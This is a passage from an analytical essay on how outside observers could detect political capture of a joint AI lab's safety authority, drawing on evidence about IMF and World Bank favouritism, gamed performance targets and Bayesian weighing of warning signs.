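Countries took part in IMF programmes in 34% of the years when they held a temporary seat and 28% of the years when they didn't. Among low- and middle-income countries, the gap was more than ten percentage points. Some countries borrow more than others whether or not they have a seat, and allowing for this reduced the overall gap from six points to 4.2. Loans to countries with seats were no larger, but they came with an average of 17 conditions, compared with 21 for other countries. The data on conditions cover only 38 countries between 1997 and 2003, few of which held a seat, so that result is tentative.

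The seats probably caused the extra loans. Term limits and regional rotation largely determine when a country gets a seat, and its need for money has little influence. Participation in IMF programmes was normal before a country's term and returned to normal afterwards, whereas a lasting change in the country's economy or reputation would have had a longer effect. During the Cold War, the pattern held for countries outside the two main military alliances but not for members, whose votes were presumably harder to change or already secure.

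*Buying Votes and International Organizations* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2018) added data on how countries voted between 1960 and 2015. States less closely allied with the United States got IMF loans when they voted with it. Temporary members that voted against the United States got no such benefit, so publicity or prestige from the seat can't easily explain the loans.

Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland couldn't tell whether the large shareholders offered loans or the temporary members asked for them, expecting approval. The evidence therefore doesn't prove intent and action, as Carpenter and Moss require. Cheng and colleagues also cite a 2021 paper by Copelovitch and Powers that challenges the wider finding.

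Single cases are much weaker evidence. Tanzania got its first IMF programme in 1975, the year it first joined the Security Council, on notably mild conditions. An IMF spokesman attributed the country's loans largely to the oil crisis, which is plausible. The coincidence is suspicious mainly because researchers have found the same pattern across many countries and several decades.

### Faster preparation at the World Bank

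World Bank development projects show a similar pattern. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009), in *Development aid and international politics*, compared 157 countries between 1970 and 2004 and found that those with temporary Security Council seats got more projects, though not larger loans. The increase came in the second year of the term, possibly because the Bank started extra projects when a country took its seat but needed time to prepare them.

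The economist Christopher Kilby suspected that the Bank was also preparing these projects faster. The Bank publishes the date its board approves a project but not the date staff begin work on it. In a draft of *The Political Economy of Project Preparation*, Kilby (2011) instead used the project's identification number, which the Bank assigns as soon as staff produce documents or spend money on the project. Since the 1990s, the Bank has assigned these numbers in sequence from a single pool, so projects with neighbouring numbers began at about the same time. Kilby used the quickest approvals in each part of the sequence as a baseline, since a project approved long after its neighbours must have taken longer to prepare.

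Graham (2013), in a summary of Kilby's published article (2013), gives the size of the effects:

| Borrowing country | Reduction in preparation time |
| --- | --- |
| Votes with the United States on important UN matters | 126 days (25%) |
| Holds a temporary Security Council seat | 97 days (18%) |
| Has a national on the World Bank's board | 52 days (10%) |

The Security Council result is the most likely to be causal, again because the seats rotate. Governments choose how to vote at the UN, by contrast, so those that side with the United States may differ from others in ways that also speed up a project. The board result is the closest parallel to a lab's authority, whose members would come from the states whose projects they review. But a director could speed up her country's projects either by favouring them or by explaining to officials at home what the Bank's staff want to see.

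Shorter preparation appears to worsen project outcomes, not only remove delays. *Assessing the impact of World Bank preparation on project outcomes* (Kilby, 2015) isolated the part of preparation time that depended on politics and was unrelated to a project's quality. It found that projects with longer preparation were significantly more likely to earn satisfactory ratings, although the size of the effect depended on how economically vulnerable the borrower was.

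The World Bank also attaches environmental and social safeguards to some projects, which are the nearest equivalent here to a lab's safety conditions. *The Political Economy of World Bank Lending* (Gallagher and Kilby, 2018) found that projects were less likely to have safeguards when the borrower held a temporary Security Council seat. It also found that safeguards did not significantly improve project outcomes, though a project can achieve its own aims and still harm its neighbours. Counting only a lab's approvals would miss this kind of favour, because the favoured state would get the same decision as everyone else but with fewer conditions.

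### Favouring allies and penalising rivals

State influence can also make a reviewer stricter. IMF and World Bank staff jointly rate the risk that poor countries will be unable to pay their debts. Forecasts and thresholds produce a provisional rating, which staff can adjust using their own judgment. To study these adjustments, Lang and Presbitero (2018), in *Room for discretion?*, recalculated the provisional rating for 377 assessments and compared it with the one that staff published, as Cheng and colleagues describe the method. Countries aligned with the major shareholders got better ratings than the calculation implied, especially in election years.

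Cheng and colleagues extended the work to 1,013 assessments of 78 countries between 2005 and 2024. Countries aligned with the United States got better ratings and more optimistic forecasts than their economies justified, and those aligned with China got worse ratings and more pessimistic forecasts. The second result might reflect justified caution by staff rather than bias if lenders or borrowers had hidden more of the debts of China's partners.

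If the bias is real, it needn't have come from orders. Cheng and colleagues note that these assessments don't directly affect staff careers, and that staff may have absorbed the outlook of the most powerful members. A seconded reviewer at a lab could likewise favour her own country's project without anyone at home asking her to.

### Better submissions and open instructions

Richer states will probably send better submissions, because they have more engineers, more computing power for tests and more experience of what the authority wants. Their projects should therefore be approved faster even if every member is impartial. At the World Bank, the quality of the borrower's institutions had little effect on preparation time, so the borrower's competence is a poor explanation for faster preparation there. A lab would need to check separately whether competence explains faster approvals by its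 own authority.

One way to test whether better preparation explains faster reviews is to remove the names of states from the submissions and ask outside experts to score how complete each one is. Suppose reviews take six weeks on average for State A's projects and ten weeks for everyone else's. Preparation explains most of the gap if equally complete submissions from other states take six and a half weeks, and none of it if they still take ten.

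A reviewer's nationality can also have an innocent effect. She may finish sooner because she knows the team's methods and can read its notes in the original language, but this should also help her find faults. If she is faster than her colleagues and asks for at least as many substantial changes, her familiarity is probably useful. It is more worrying if she is fast and asks for hardly any changes.

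Member states can also influence the authority legitimately. They would own the lab, and its founding treaty would presumably let them give the authority some instructions. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) describes it as natural for governments to influence the policy initiatives of an organisation they belong to. Suppose the treaty allows the states, by a two-thirds vote, to lower the required number of blocked attacks from 95 to 92 or to put medical models first in the queue. The authority would be doing its job by following such an instruction, even an unwise one.

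The treaty should authorise the instruction, and the states should publish it before the review and apply it to every state's projects. An observer can check all three. The instruction should also leave the members free to decide whether a particular model meets the standard. An instruction that changes the limit to 92 leaves them that decision, but an instruction to find State A's model safe does not, even if the states issue it openly.

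The boundary is less clear when states bargain. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland suggest that trading favours may be necessary to keep powerful countries working through international institutions. A joint lab might face the same choice if its largest contributor threatened to leave over a halted project. The other states could vote openly to make an exception and put the authority's objection on record. That may be a bad decision, but the public would know who made it, and the authority would not have to call an unsafe model safe.

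### Too few decisions to compare

The IMF researchers had more than 7,000 observations, each covering one country in one year. A joint lab with eight submissions a year would have far fewer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 28% and 34%, at the usual 5% level of significance, an observer would need a sample in each group of about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.28 × 0.72 + 0.34 × 0.66) / 0.06² ≈ 930.

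That is 1,860 decisions, or more than 230 years' work for the lab.

Review times contain more information than yes-or-no decisions. Suppose State A leads 12 of 24 projects and other states lead the rest, and reviews average ten weeks with a standard deviation of two. The standard error of the difference between the groups is about 0.8 weeks. An 18% reduction, the size of the Security Council effect at the World Bank, would be 1.8 weeks, or 2.2 standard errors, which is just enough to detect. If the standard deviation were four weeks, the same reduction would be only 1.1 standard errors, too small to distinguish from chance.

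The projects would also differ in other ways besides their lead state. If the lab builds one large model at a time, State A might lead in the first year and State B in the third, when the model is more capable and the tests are better. A faster review for B could reflect any of these changes. The Security Council studies avoided much of this problem because many countries entered and left their seats at different times. At a lab, the largest contributor would probably always have a nominee on the authority, so an observer could not see how its projects fared without one.

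A lab could create some of the missing variation by rotating the authority's chair on a timetable fixed years ahead and drawing lead reviewers by lot for each submission. If State A's projects got lighter conditions only when one of its nationals was drawn as lead reviewer, the quality of its submissions couldn't easily explain the difference. The bunching of approvals discussed earlier would also be easier to interpret if some states' political calendars fell well away from the lab's launch dates.

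With so few cases, an observer must also be careful about how many patterns she looks for. Suppose three states each led eight of the 24 projects, and the authority waived a required test three times, always for State A. If the waivers were random, the chance of all three going to A would be

C(8, 3) / C(24, 3) = 56 / 2,024 ≈ 2.8%.

But she would have been equally suspicious if all three had gone to B or C, so the relevant chance is about 8%. It rises further if she also looks for patterns involving elections, launch dates and the nationality of reviewers. Before she sees the decisions, she should write down which patterns she expects from each possible captor.

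### How frank IMF staff were with large members

When there are too few decisions to analyze statistically, staff can describe the influence they have seen. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office examined why, between 2004 and 2007, the IMF gave so few clear warnings of the coming financial crisis. The office works independently of IMF management, and it drew on interviews, surveys and internal documents.

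IMF teams seemed more comfortable giving harsh assessments to emerging economies and smaller advanced ones than to large members. Staff who worked on some large advanced economies described heavy pressure from officials to tone down criticism. Those who worked on the United States reported no overt pressure, but many staff believed there were limits to how far they could criticise the largest shareholders. One explained, "you're owned by these governments." Staff also expected management to side with a country's officials in a dispute, and knew of a few cases in which officials had asked for a team member to be replaced.

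In October 2009, one IMF department surveyed its staff about what had gone wrong. Just under half of its economists agreed that their "ideas and opinions are considered and listened to". One respondent complained of "no courage to take on countries, especially G7", the group of large advanced economies. The evaluation doesn't give the number of replies or the response rate, and staff may have welcomed an explanation that blamed their superiors. In a separate survey of government officials, 86% of respondents from large emerging economies said that the IMF's monitoring served its largest shareholders. The IMF had often criticized those officials, so they were hardly neutral.

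The evaluation reports no effect size comparable to Kilby's 97 days and gives limited support for a causal reading. Several sources agree that large members got gentler treatment, and staff described how this happened. But the evaluators doubted that politics was a major cause of the missed warnings, with the possible exception of self-censorship, and put more weight on groupthink and poor analysis. IMF staff largely agreed with American and British officials that those countries' banks were sound, and were reluctant to challenge central banks that had better data and many highly qualified economists. In a press release, the IMF (2011) said its management and staff broadly endorsed the recommendations, which included stronger incentives for staff to "speak truth to power".

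A lab could use the protected survey methods described earlier to ask its reviewers about pressure from governments. The questions would have to name the source of the pressure, because a reviewer who answers yes to "Have you felt pressure to approve a model?" may mean pressure from her manager or from her embassy.

### When every party wants the same approval

All these comparisons work only if some parties don't get the favour. The Security Council studies would have found no difference if the IMF had treated every country as if it held a seat.

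A joint lab could easily end up in that position. Suppose a rival outside the lab is about to release a powerful model, and management and every member state want the lab's own model out first. A fully captured authority would approve it quickly, whichever state led the project and whoever reviewed it. An observer who compared approvals across states would find no favouritism, but she would find none in an honest authority either, so the result should hardly change her estimate of capture. She also couldn't test whether the authority sides with management against a state, because they wouldn't disagree.

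She would then need a standard that none of these parties controls. One example comes from the UNESCO World Heritage Committee, which is made up of 21 member states. Two outside expert bodies assess the sites that countries nominate for the World Heritage List. They can recommend that the committee list a site, ask for more information, send the nomination back for substantial revision, or reject it. The committee then decides, nearly always by consensus.

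*The politicization of UNESCO World Heritage decision making* (Bertacchini, Liuzza and colleagues, 2016) compares the experts' advice with the committee's decisions on 290 nominations between 2003 and 2012. The experts recommended something less than listing for 131 sites, and the committee gave 89 of those a better result than advised. It gave a worse result to only seven of the 290. If the committee had simply judged heritage differently from the experts, we would expect it to have downgraded more sites, particularly among the 159 that the experts wanted to list, but it downgraded only five of those.

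An observer can see this imbalance without comparing countries. Every state on the committee may hope to have its own sites listed one day, so all of them could gain from generous listing decisions. Bertacchini and colleagues accept that members can honestly disagree with the experts. But according to a summary of the research, *The Politicization in the Selection of UNESCO World Heritage Sites*, economic and political factors were more likely to shape the decision when the experts' advice was negative.

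For a lab, the equivalent would be a parallel review by people with no stake in the release, or a limit that the states set before they knew which model they would want. Experts from the member states may share their governments' hurry. Experts from a rival state might instead want to slow the lab down, so if they could examine the evidence and found no serious fault, that would support the approval more strongly than praise from any member. A neutral expert could check whether any fault they reported was real.

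The benchmark can show that the authority approved something it should have refused, but not who was responsible. In a 2005 speech, the IMF's chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, warned that financial innovation could make a severe crisis more likely. The IMF put the speech on its website and did not follow it up. The financial crisis showed that Rajan had been right to worry, but the evaluators still had to interview staff to find out why nobody had acted. They mostly found people who had sincerely believed that the banks were safe.

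## Staged indicators, and reading several together

Most of the tests described so far work best when nobody at the lab is shaping the record to impress observers, which becomes less likely once observers announce what they count. A captured authority, or whoever captured it, could produce an occasional halt, a dissent and some well-written reasons while still approving every model that matters. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once somebody uses it to control behaviour.

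### Altered dates at a veterans' hospital

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former soldiers, set a goal of seeing patients within 14 days and wrote it into employees' performance contracts. Schedulers entered each patient's "desired date" for care and measured the wait from that date. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) describes the results in Phoenix, Arizona.

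Of 79 employees involved in scheduling, 30 told investigators that they had used the wrong desired date, which made the wait look like zero days. Eleven said they had "fixed" waits of more than 14 days, or that someone had told them to. This meant rebooking the patient for the same appointment with a later desired date, which shortened the recorded wait but not the actual one. The investigators also found more than 3,500 veterans waiting for appointments who weren't on the official waiting list. They opened investigations at 93 VA sites, and the department's acting head removed the 14-day goal from the contracts.

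The trick was easy because people entered the figures used to measure their own performance. A lab's staff could use the same trick with the date of a submission or a decision.

A measure can still be useful when some people game it. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, studied a target for English ambulances to reach 75% of possibly life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. About a third of the services had manually "corrected" response times, and at some of them the number of responses dropped suddenly just after eight minutes. At another service, times clustered at every whole minute only because staff had rounded them.

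The corrections improved a service's figures by 6% at most, while reported performance had risen by up to 20%. Much of the improvement was therefore real, and an observer who dismissed all the figures after finding the false times would have missed it. Bevan and Hamblin worried more about how services defined a life-threatening call. The share of calls put in this category varied fivefold between services, and a service can meet a target more easily if it decides which calls count.

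### What each indicator would cost to stage

The table ranks staged evidence from the easiest to the hardest for a lab's management to produce. Nobody has measured this difficulty, so the order is a judgment.

| Staged evidence | How management could produce it | Cost to management |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long, fluent reasons | Have an AI model draft them | Almost nothing |
| One dissent | Let a member oppose a release that will pass anyway | Almost nothing, unless she persuades others |
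| Approvals spread across the calendar | Submit important models earlier and hold back minor approvals | Some planning and a few late minor releases |
| A halt | Stop a minor release | A little revenue and an annoyed team |
| A reassuring staff survey | Coach the staff | Little if management runs the survey, but a real risk of exposure if outsiders do |
| A delayed flagship | Let the authority stop the model management most wants | Much of what it gained by capturing the authority |

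**Written reasons** have probably lost the most value, because AI models can now produce them in minutes. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied a similar loss on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. In April 2023 the site gave some workers a tool that wrote cover letters tailored to each job. Before then, workers who tailored their letters were more likely to hear back from employers. Afterwards, the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply fell by 52%.

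It fell even for letters that workers had written without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell which were which. Employers began to rely more on workers' past ratings. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used a simulation based on the same site to estimate what would happen if written applications gave employers no information about ability. Employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

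An honest safety authority faces the same problem as the able worker. It may spend weeks on its reasons, but readers will give them less weight if a captured authority can publish something equally polished within hours. A new authority also has no track record for readers to judge. It can still publish things that are hard to write without doing the work, such as a condition under which it would refuse, dated before the test results came in.

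**A licensed dissenter** is nearly as easy to stage. In the earlier worked example, an 8–1 approval was more reassuring than a 9–0 one, so a captor who knew this would want one member to vote no. But an appointed critic isn't always a sham. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that for about four centuries the Catholic Church paid an official, the devil's advocate, to argue against every candidate for sainthood. John Paul II took away the office's power in 1983 and went on to create more saints than any earlier pope. He may have weakened the office because he wanted more saints, but either way the official had apparently made a difference. An observer should ask whether the dissenter ever changes a decision.

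**A coached survey** stays secret only if many people keep quiet. If 100 employees know about the coaching, and each has an independent 2% chance of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

**Halts for show** would make both a refusal and a record without refusals weaker evidence about capture. With the approval rates assumed earlier (99% for a captured authority and 95% for an honest one), 21% of captured authorities and 71% of honest ones would refuse at least one of 24 submissions. An observer who saw a refusal could lower her estimate of the probability of capture from 20% to 7%. If half of all captured authorities arranged a refusal, the 21% would rise to 61%, and she could lower her estimate only to 18%. A record with no refusals would also be weaker evidence of capture, because fewer captured authorities would have one. Its likelihood ratio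 would fall from 2.7 to about 1.3.

### Why a delayed flagship is stronger evidence

Evidence isn't convincing just because producing it takes a sacrifice, since an honest authority and a captured one might both be willing to make it. The evidence separates them only if the captured one has to sacrifice more. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, state the standard condition, which comes from the economist Michael Spence: people of different quality reveal themselves fully when those who really are better sacrifice less to send a better-looking signal.

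Delaying a flagship release comes close to meeting this condition. The delay costs the lab the same money whether its authority is honest or captured, but an honest authority gets the safeguard it wanted, while a captor loses the release that made capture worthwhile. Suppose 60% of honest authorities and 5% of captured ones delay a flagship release at some point in three years. The likelihood ratio for capture is then 0.05/0.6, or one twelfth, so a single delay would lower an observer's suspicion of capture from 20% to 2%.

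Even a safety halt that delays a launch can be staged. If a model isn't finished on time, management could ask the authority to announce the delay as a safety halt. The observer therefore needs evidence from before the halt that the model was ready and the launch date was firm. A delay is also no evidence against capture by a member state that wants to slow the lab down.

For cheaper evidence, the observer has to decide how much weight to give a measure that people can game. In Frankel and Kartik's model, more weight leads to more gaming. If *b* is the weight,

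observed score = true quality + *b* × gaming ability.

Suppose quality and gaming ability are unrelated and vary equally (each with a variance of 1). The average squared error in the observer's estimate of quality is then

(1 − *b*)² + *b*⁴.

An observer who ignores the score (*b* = 0) has an error of 1. So does one who takes it at face value (*b* = 1), because the gaming cancels everything she learns. If she keeps adjusting the weight *b* to fit the latest data, she settles at about 0.68, with an error of 0.32. The error is lowest, at 0.29, when the weight is about 0.59.

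She has to commit to the lower weight in advance and keep to it. Once people game the score less, it becomes more informative, and she will be tempted by the new data to use a weight of about 0.74. If she does, the gaming returns. Commitment is especially hard when there are many observers, since a newspaper gains little by ignoring a striking statistic that its rivals will print. Frankel and Kartik make a similar point about competing banks that use the same credit data. The model is deliberately simple, so its numbers are only illustrative, but the advice to rely on gameable measures less than the current data would justify seems sound.

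### Combining the evidence

Suppose an observer of the invented nine-member authority starts with a 20% suspicion of capture, or odds of 0.25. She has three pieces of evidence, with illustrative likelihood ratios:

- 24 approvals out of 24, with the ratio of 2.7 calculated earlier
- approvals bunched before launches, with a ratio of 2
- a staff survey in which many employees report pressure, with a ratio of 3

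If the three are independent, she multiplies them:

0.25 × 2.7 × 2 × 3 = 4.05.

Odds of 4.05 are a probability of about 80%. None of the three would have raised her suspicion above 43% alone.

Independence here means that captured authorities with bunched approvals are no more likely than other captured authorities to have an unhappy staff, and that the same is true among honest ones. This may well be false, because an understaffed authority would rush to meet deadlines, and its tired employees might describe the rush as pressure. If both signs come from understaffing, the observer would count one fact twice. If she counts only the stronger sign, the odds are 0.25 × 2.7 × 3, or about 2.0, and her suspicion is 67%.

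This shortcut is exact only in a special case. Suppose 60% of captured authorities and 30% of honest ones bunch their approvals, and 60% of captured authorities and 20% of honest ones have a survey like this. The share of each group with both signs depends on whether authorities with one sign are more or less likely to have the other.

| How the two signs overlap | Captured authorities with both | Honest authorities with both | Joint ratio | Suspicion |
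| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent in both groups | 36% | 6% | 6 | 80% |
| A bad survey never occurs without bunching | 60% | 20% | 3 | 67% |
| The same overlap, but only in honest authorities | 36% | 20% | 1.8 | 55% |

The last row could apply if understaffing produces both signs together at honest labs, while captors produce them separately. The 67% is therefore not a lower limit. To find out which row applies, the observer could check whether employees complained about workload or about a manager's demands. She could also check whether both signs fade after the authority hires more reviewers, as they should if understaffing caused them.

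She also has to include the evidence that points the other way. If she checked ten indicators and reported only the three alarming ones, the 80% would be misleading. If the other seven were each mildly reassuring, with independent ratios of 0.8, they would multiply the odds of 4.05 by 0.8⁷, giving about 0.85, or a suspicion of 46%. One genuine delay of a flagship, with its ratio of one twelfth, would lower the 80% to 25%, a larger drop than from all seven together.

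### The cost of each error

A false accusation can discredit an honest authority and make its later halts easier to ignore. Carpenter and Moss write that people who casually allege capture often demand that the government abandon the agency, and that such claims may strengthen a wider belief that capture is unavoidable. If governments closed a joint lab's authority because of a mistaken accusation, management might face no check.

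Public criticism can also prompt a regulator to become more active for a time. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Does the SEC Respond to Reputation Shocks?* (2026), by the accounting scholars James Blann and Roger White, examines a scandal at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. In April 2010 the agency's inspector general revealed that 33 employees and contractors had regularly viewed pornography at work. The misconduct had no obvious connection to the quality of anyone's investigations.

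The scandal involved six of the SEC's 11 regional offices. In the quarter when it broke, these six opened about 145% more investigations of public companies than would be expected from a comparison with the other five. The typical office went from about two new investigations to about five. The same thing happened a year later, in the quarter when the public learned which offices were involved. Each surge lasted roughly one quarter.

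The offices also seem to have sped up serious cases they had already started, so at least some of the response went beyond opening files. Blann and White can't fully separate real effort from strategic timing. A safety authority under attack might similarly halt three minor releases in a month. This wouldn't prove that its critics had been right or that it had reformed, though the critics might take it as proof of either.

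Fear of criticism can make an honest regulator look captured. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models a company that knows its own costs better than its regulator does. The company threatens to publicise any decision that is mistakenly tough, but stays quiet about mistakes in its favour. Able regulators still try to decide well, while less able ones are sometimes generous just to hide their mistakes.

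Leaver tested this explanation against bribery, using data on US state commissions that set electricity prices. If companies bribe commissioners, and find it cheaper to bribe those with long terms, longer terms should mean fewer price reviews when companies' costs fall. If commissioners instead fear embarrassment, longer terms should mean more reviews, because they worry less about their next job. The data supported the second prediction. An extra year in office was also associated with savings of roughly $20 a year for the average household.

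The result is a reason to give members of a safety authority long terms and to be careful about inferring bribery from leniency. But a company that uses threats to get lenient decisions is acting with intent, so some of this behaviour might still count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. Critics who attack only approvals would presumably create the opposite bias, towards needless halts.

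Failing to detect capture does a different kind of harm, because governments and customers keep trusting approvals that are worthless as evidence of safety. This harm can last for years. A regional VA director reported in January 2012 and again in May 2013 that the Phoenix hospital was breaking the scheduling rules, but the practices continued until a scandal in 2014.

An observer can compare the two errors with a simple rule. If *F* is the cost of acting against an honest authority and *M* is the cost of failing to act against a captured one, she should act when the probability of capture is above

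*F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose the harm of a missed capture is scored at 10, an unnecessary inquiry at 5 and a false public accusation at 40. An inquiry is then worthwhile if the probability of capture is above 5/15, or 33%, and an accusation only if it is above 40/50, or 80%. In the example, the observer would have good grounds for an inquiry whether her suspicion was 80% or 55%. An accusation would be barely justified even if the three signs were independent, and an inquiry could first find out whether they were.

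### Carpenter's capture index

In an essay republished by ProMarket, Daniel Carpenter argues that society has never agreed on which measurements and warning signs identify capture. He suggests that a US president could issue an order setting clear criteria, in effect a capture "index", for judging agencies' decisions. Officials already tend to respond when somebody reviews their decisions for fairness or for costs and benefits, so a regular review for capture might make them think harder about who was influencing them.

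The ambulance figures give this hope some support. All four countries of the United Kingdom adopted the eight-minute target, but only England used it in public ratings that could embarrass a service, and only England met it. The publicity mostly improved behaviour, but it also gave services a reason to alter their recorded response times.

Carpenter is less confident that anyone could apply an index without bias. Courts are badly suited to deciding when influence amounts to capture. Economists trained in cost-benefit analysis can identify wasteful rules, but a rule can be wasteful without being captured. Inspectors general have the right investigative powers and may already be too busy. Universities depend increasingly on money from governments and companies, and Carpenter cites evidence that business interests have influenced economists too much.

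All of these doubts would apply to a joint AI lab, whose member states might fund both the authority and the universities that judged it. A single index would also give a captor a convenient target. It would be safer to publish the separate indicators with the reasoning that connects them, and to have two or more bodies with different funders score them independently. If one body rated the authority 30% likely to be captured and another 75%, readers could look for the assumption on which they disagreed.

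### What observers can settle in advance

Observers can be biased too, and should limit this by fixing their method, starting with definitions, before they see the results. *Reporting Agency Performance* (Velikonja, 2016) found that the SEC counted follow-on cases against the same defendants as new enforcement actions. These grew from 23% to 34% of the total over the period studied. The agency reported record activity in 2014, but its core enforcement had not increased since 2002. In one case, a single investigation of 20 mining companies became 20 enforcement actions.

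Velikonja had no evidence that the SEC split cases to improve its figures. But a safety authority with equally loose definitions could count one halted project as five halts. Another US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reported that it cooperated with other authorities in 100% of investigations, but its calculation excluded every case it had not referred to them. Observers of a lab should therefore define what counts as a submission, a halt and a substantive change, and which cases belong in the denominator.

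Someone other than the authority should choose the measures, as Velikonja recommends for government agencies. GAO's *Division of Enforcement Should Document Its Procedures for Generating Public Reports* (2019) found that the SEC's enforcement division had no written procedure for compiling and checking the statistics in its annual report. The division's two directors decided at the end of the year which figures to include. An authority with that freedom could publish its dissents one year and its halts the next, depending on which looked better.

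The observers should also write down their baselines, such as the approval rate they expect from an honest authority and how they will treat signs that may share a cause. They can revise these if they publish the change and recalculate earlier results. If an independent supervisor keeps the timestamps, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, the supervisor's log should preserve every original entry, so that a correction like those in Phoenix leaves both the original and corrected dates visible.

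Captors will find it harder to stage two kinds of evidence that have to agree. Bevan and Hamblin suggest comparing ambulance times with the share of cardiac-arrest patients whose circulation returns, since faster responses should raise that share. For a lab, the forecasts of new attacks suggested earlier would provide a similar check. Observers could also announce the full list of indicators but draw lots each year to choose which to check in depth, so management would have to keep up every pretence at once.

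Finally, the observers should agree which result leads to an inquiry. The trigger might be a combined suspicion above 33%, or any approval that an outside panel considers clearly wrong. Investigators would then get access to drafts and messages and hold protected interviews, which might provide the evidence of intent and action that a charge of capture requires. If the observers also open a few inquiries at random, an inquiry will do less damage to an honest authority. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend that anyone who judges a lab's answers attach a name, date and reason to each judgment. Observers should do the same whether they clear an authority or accuse it.
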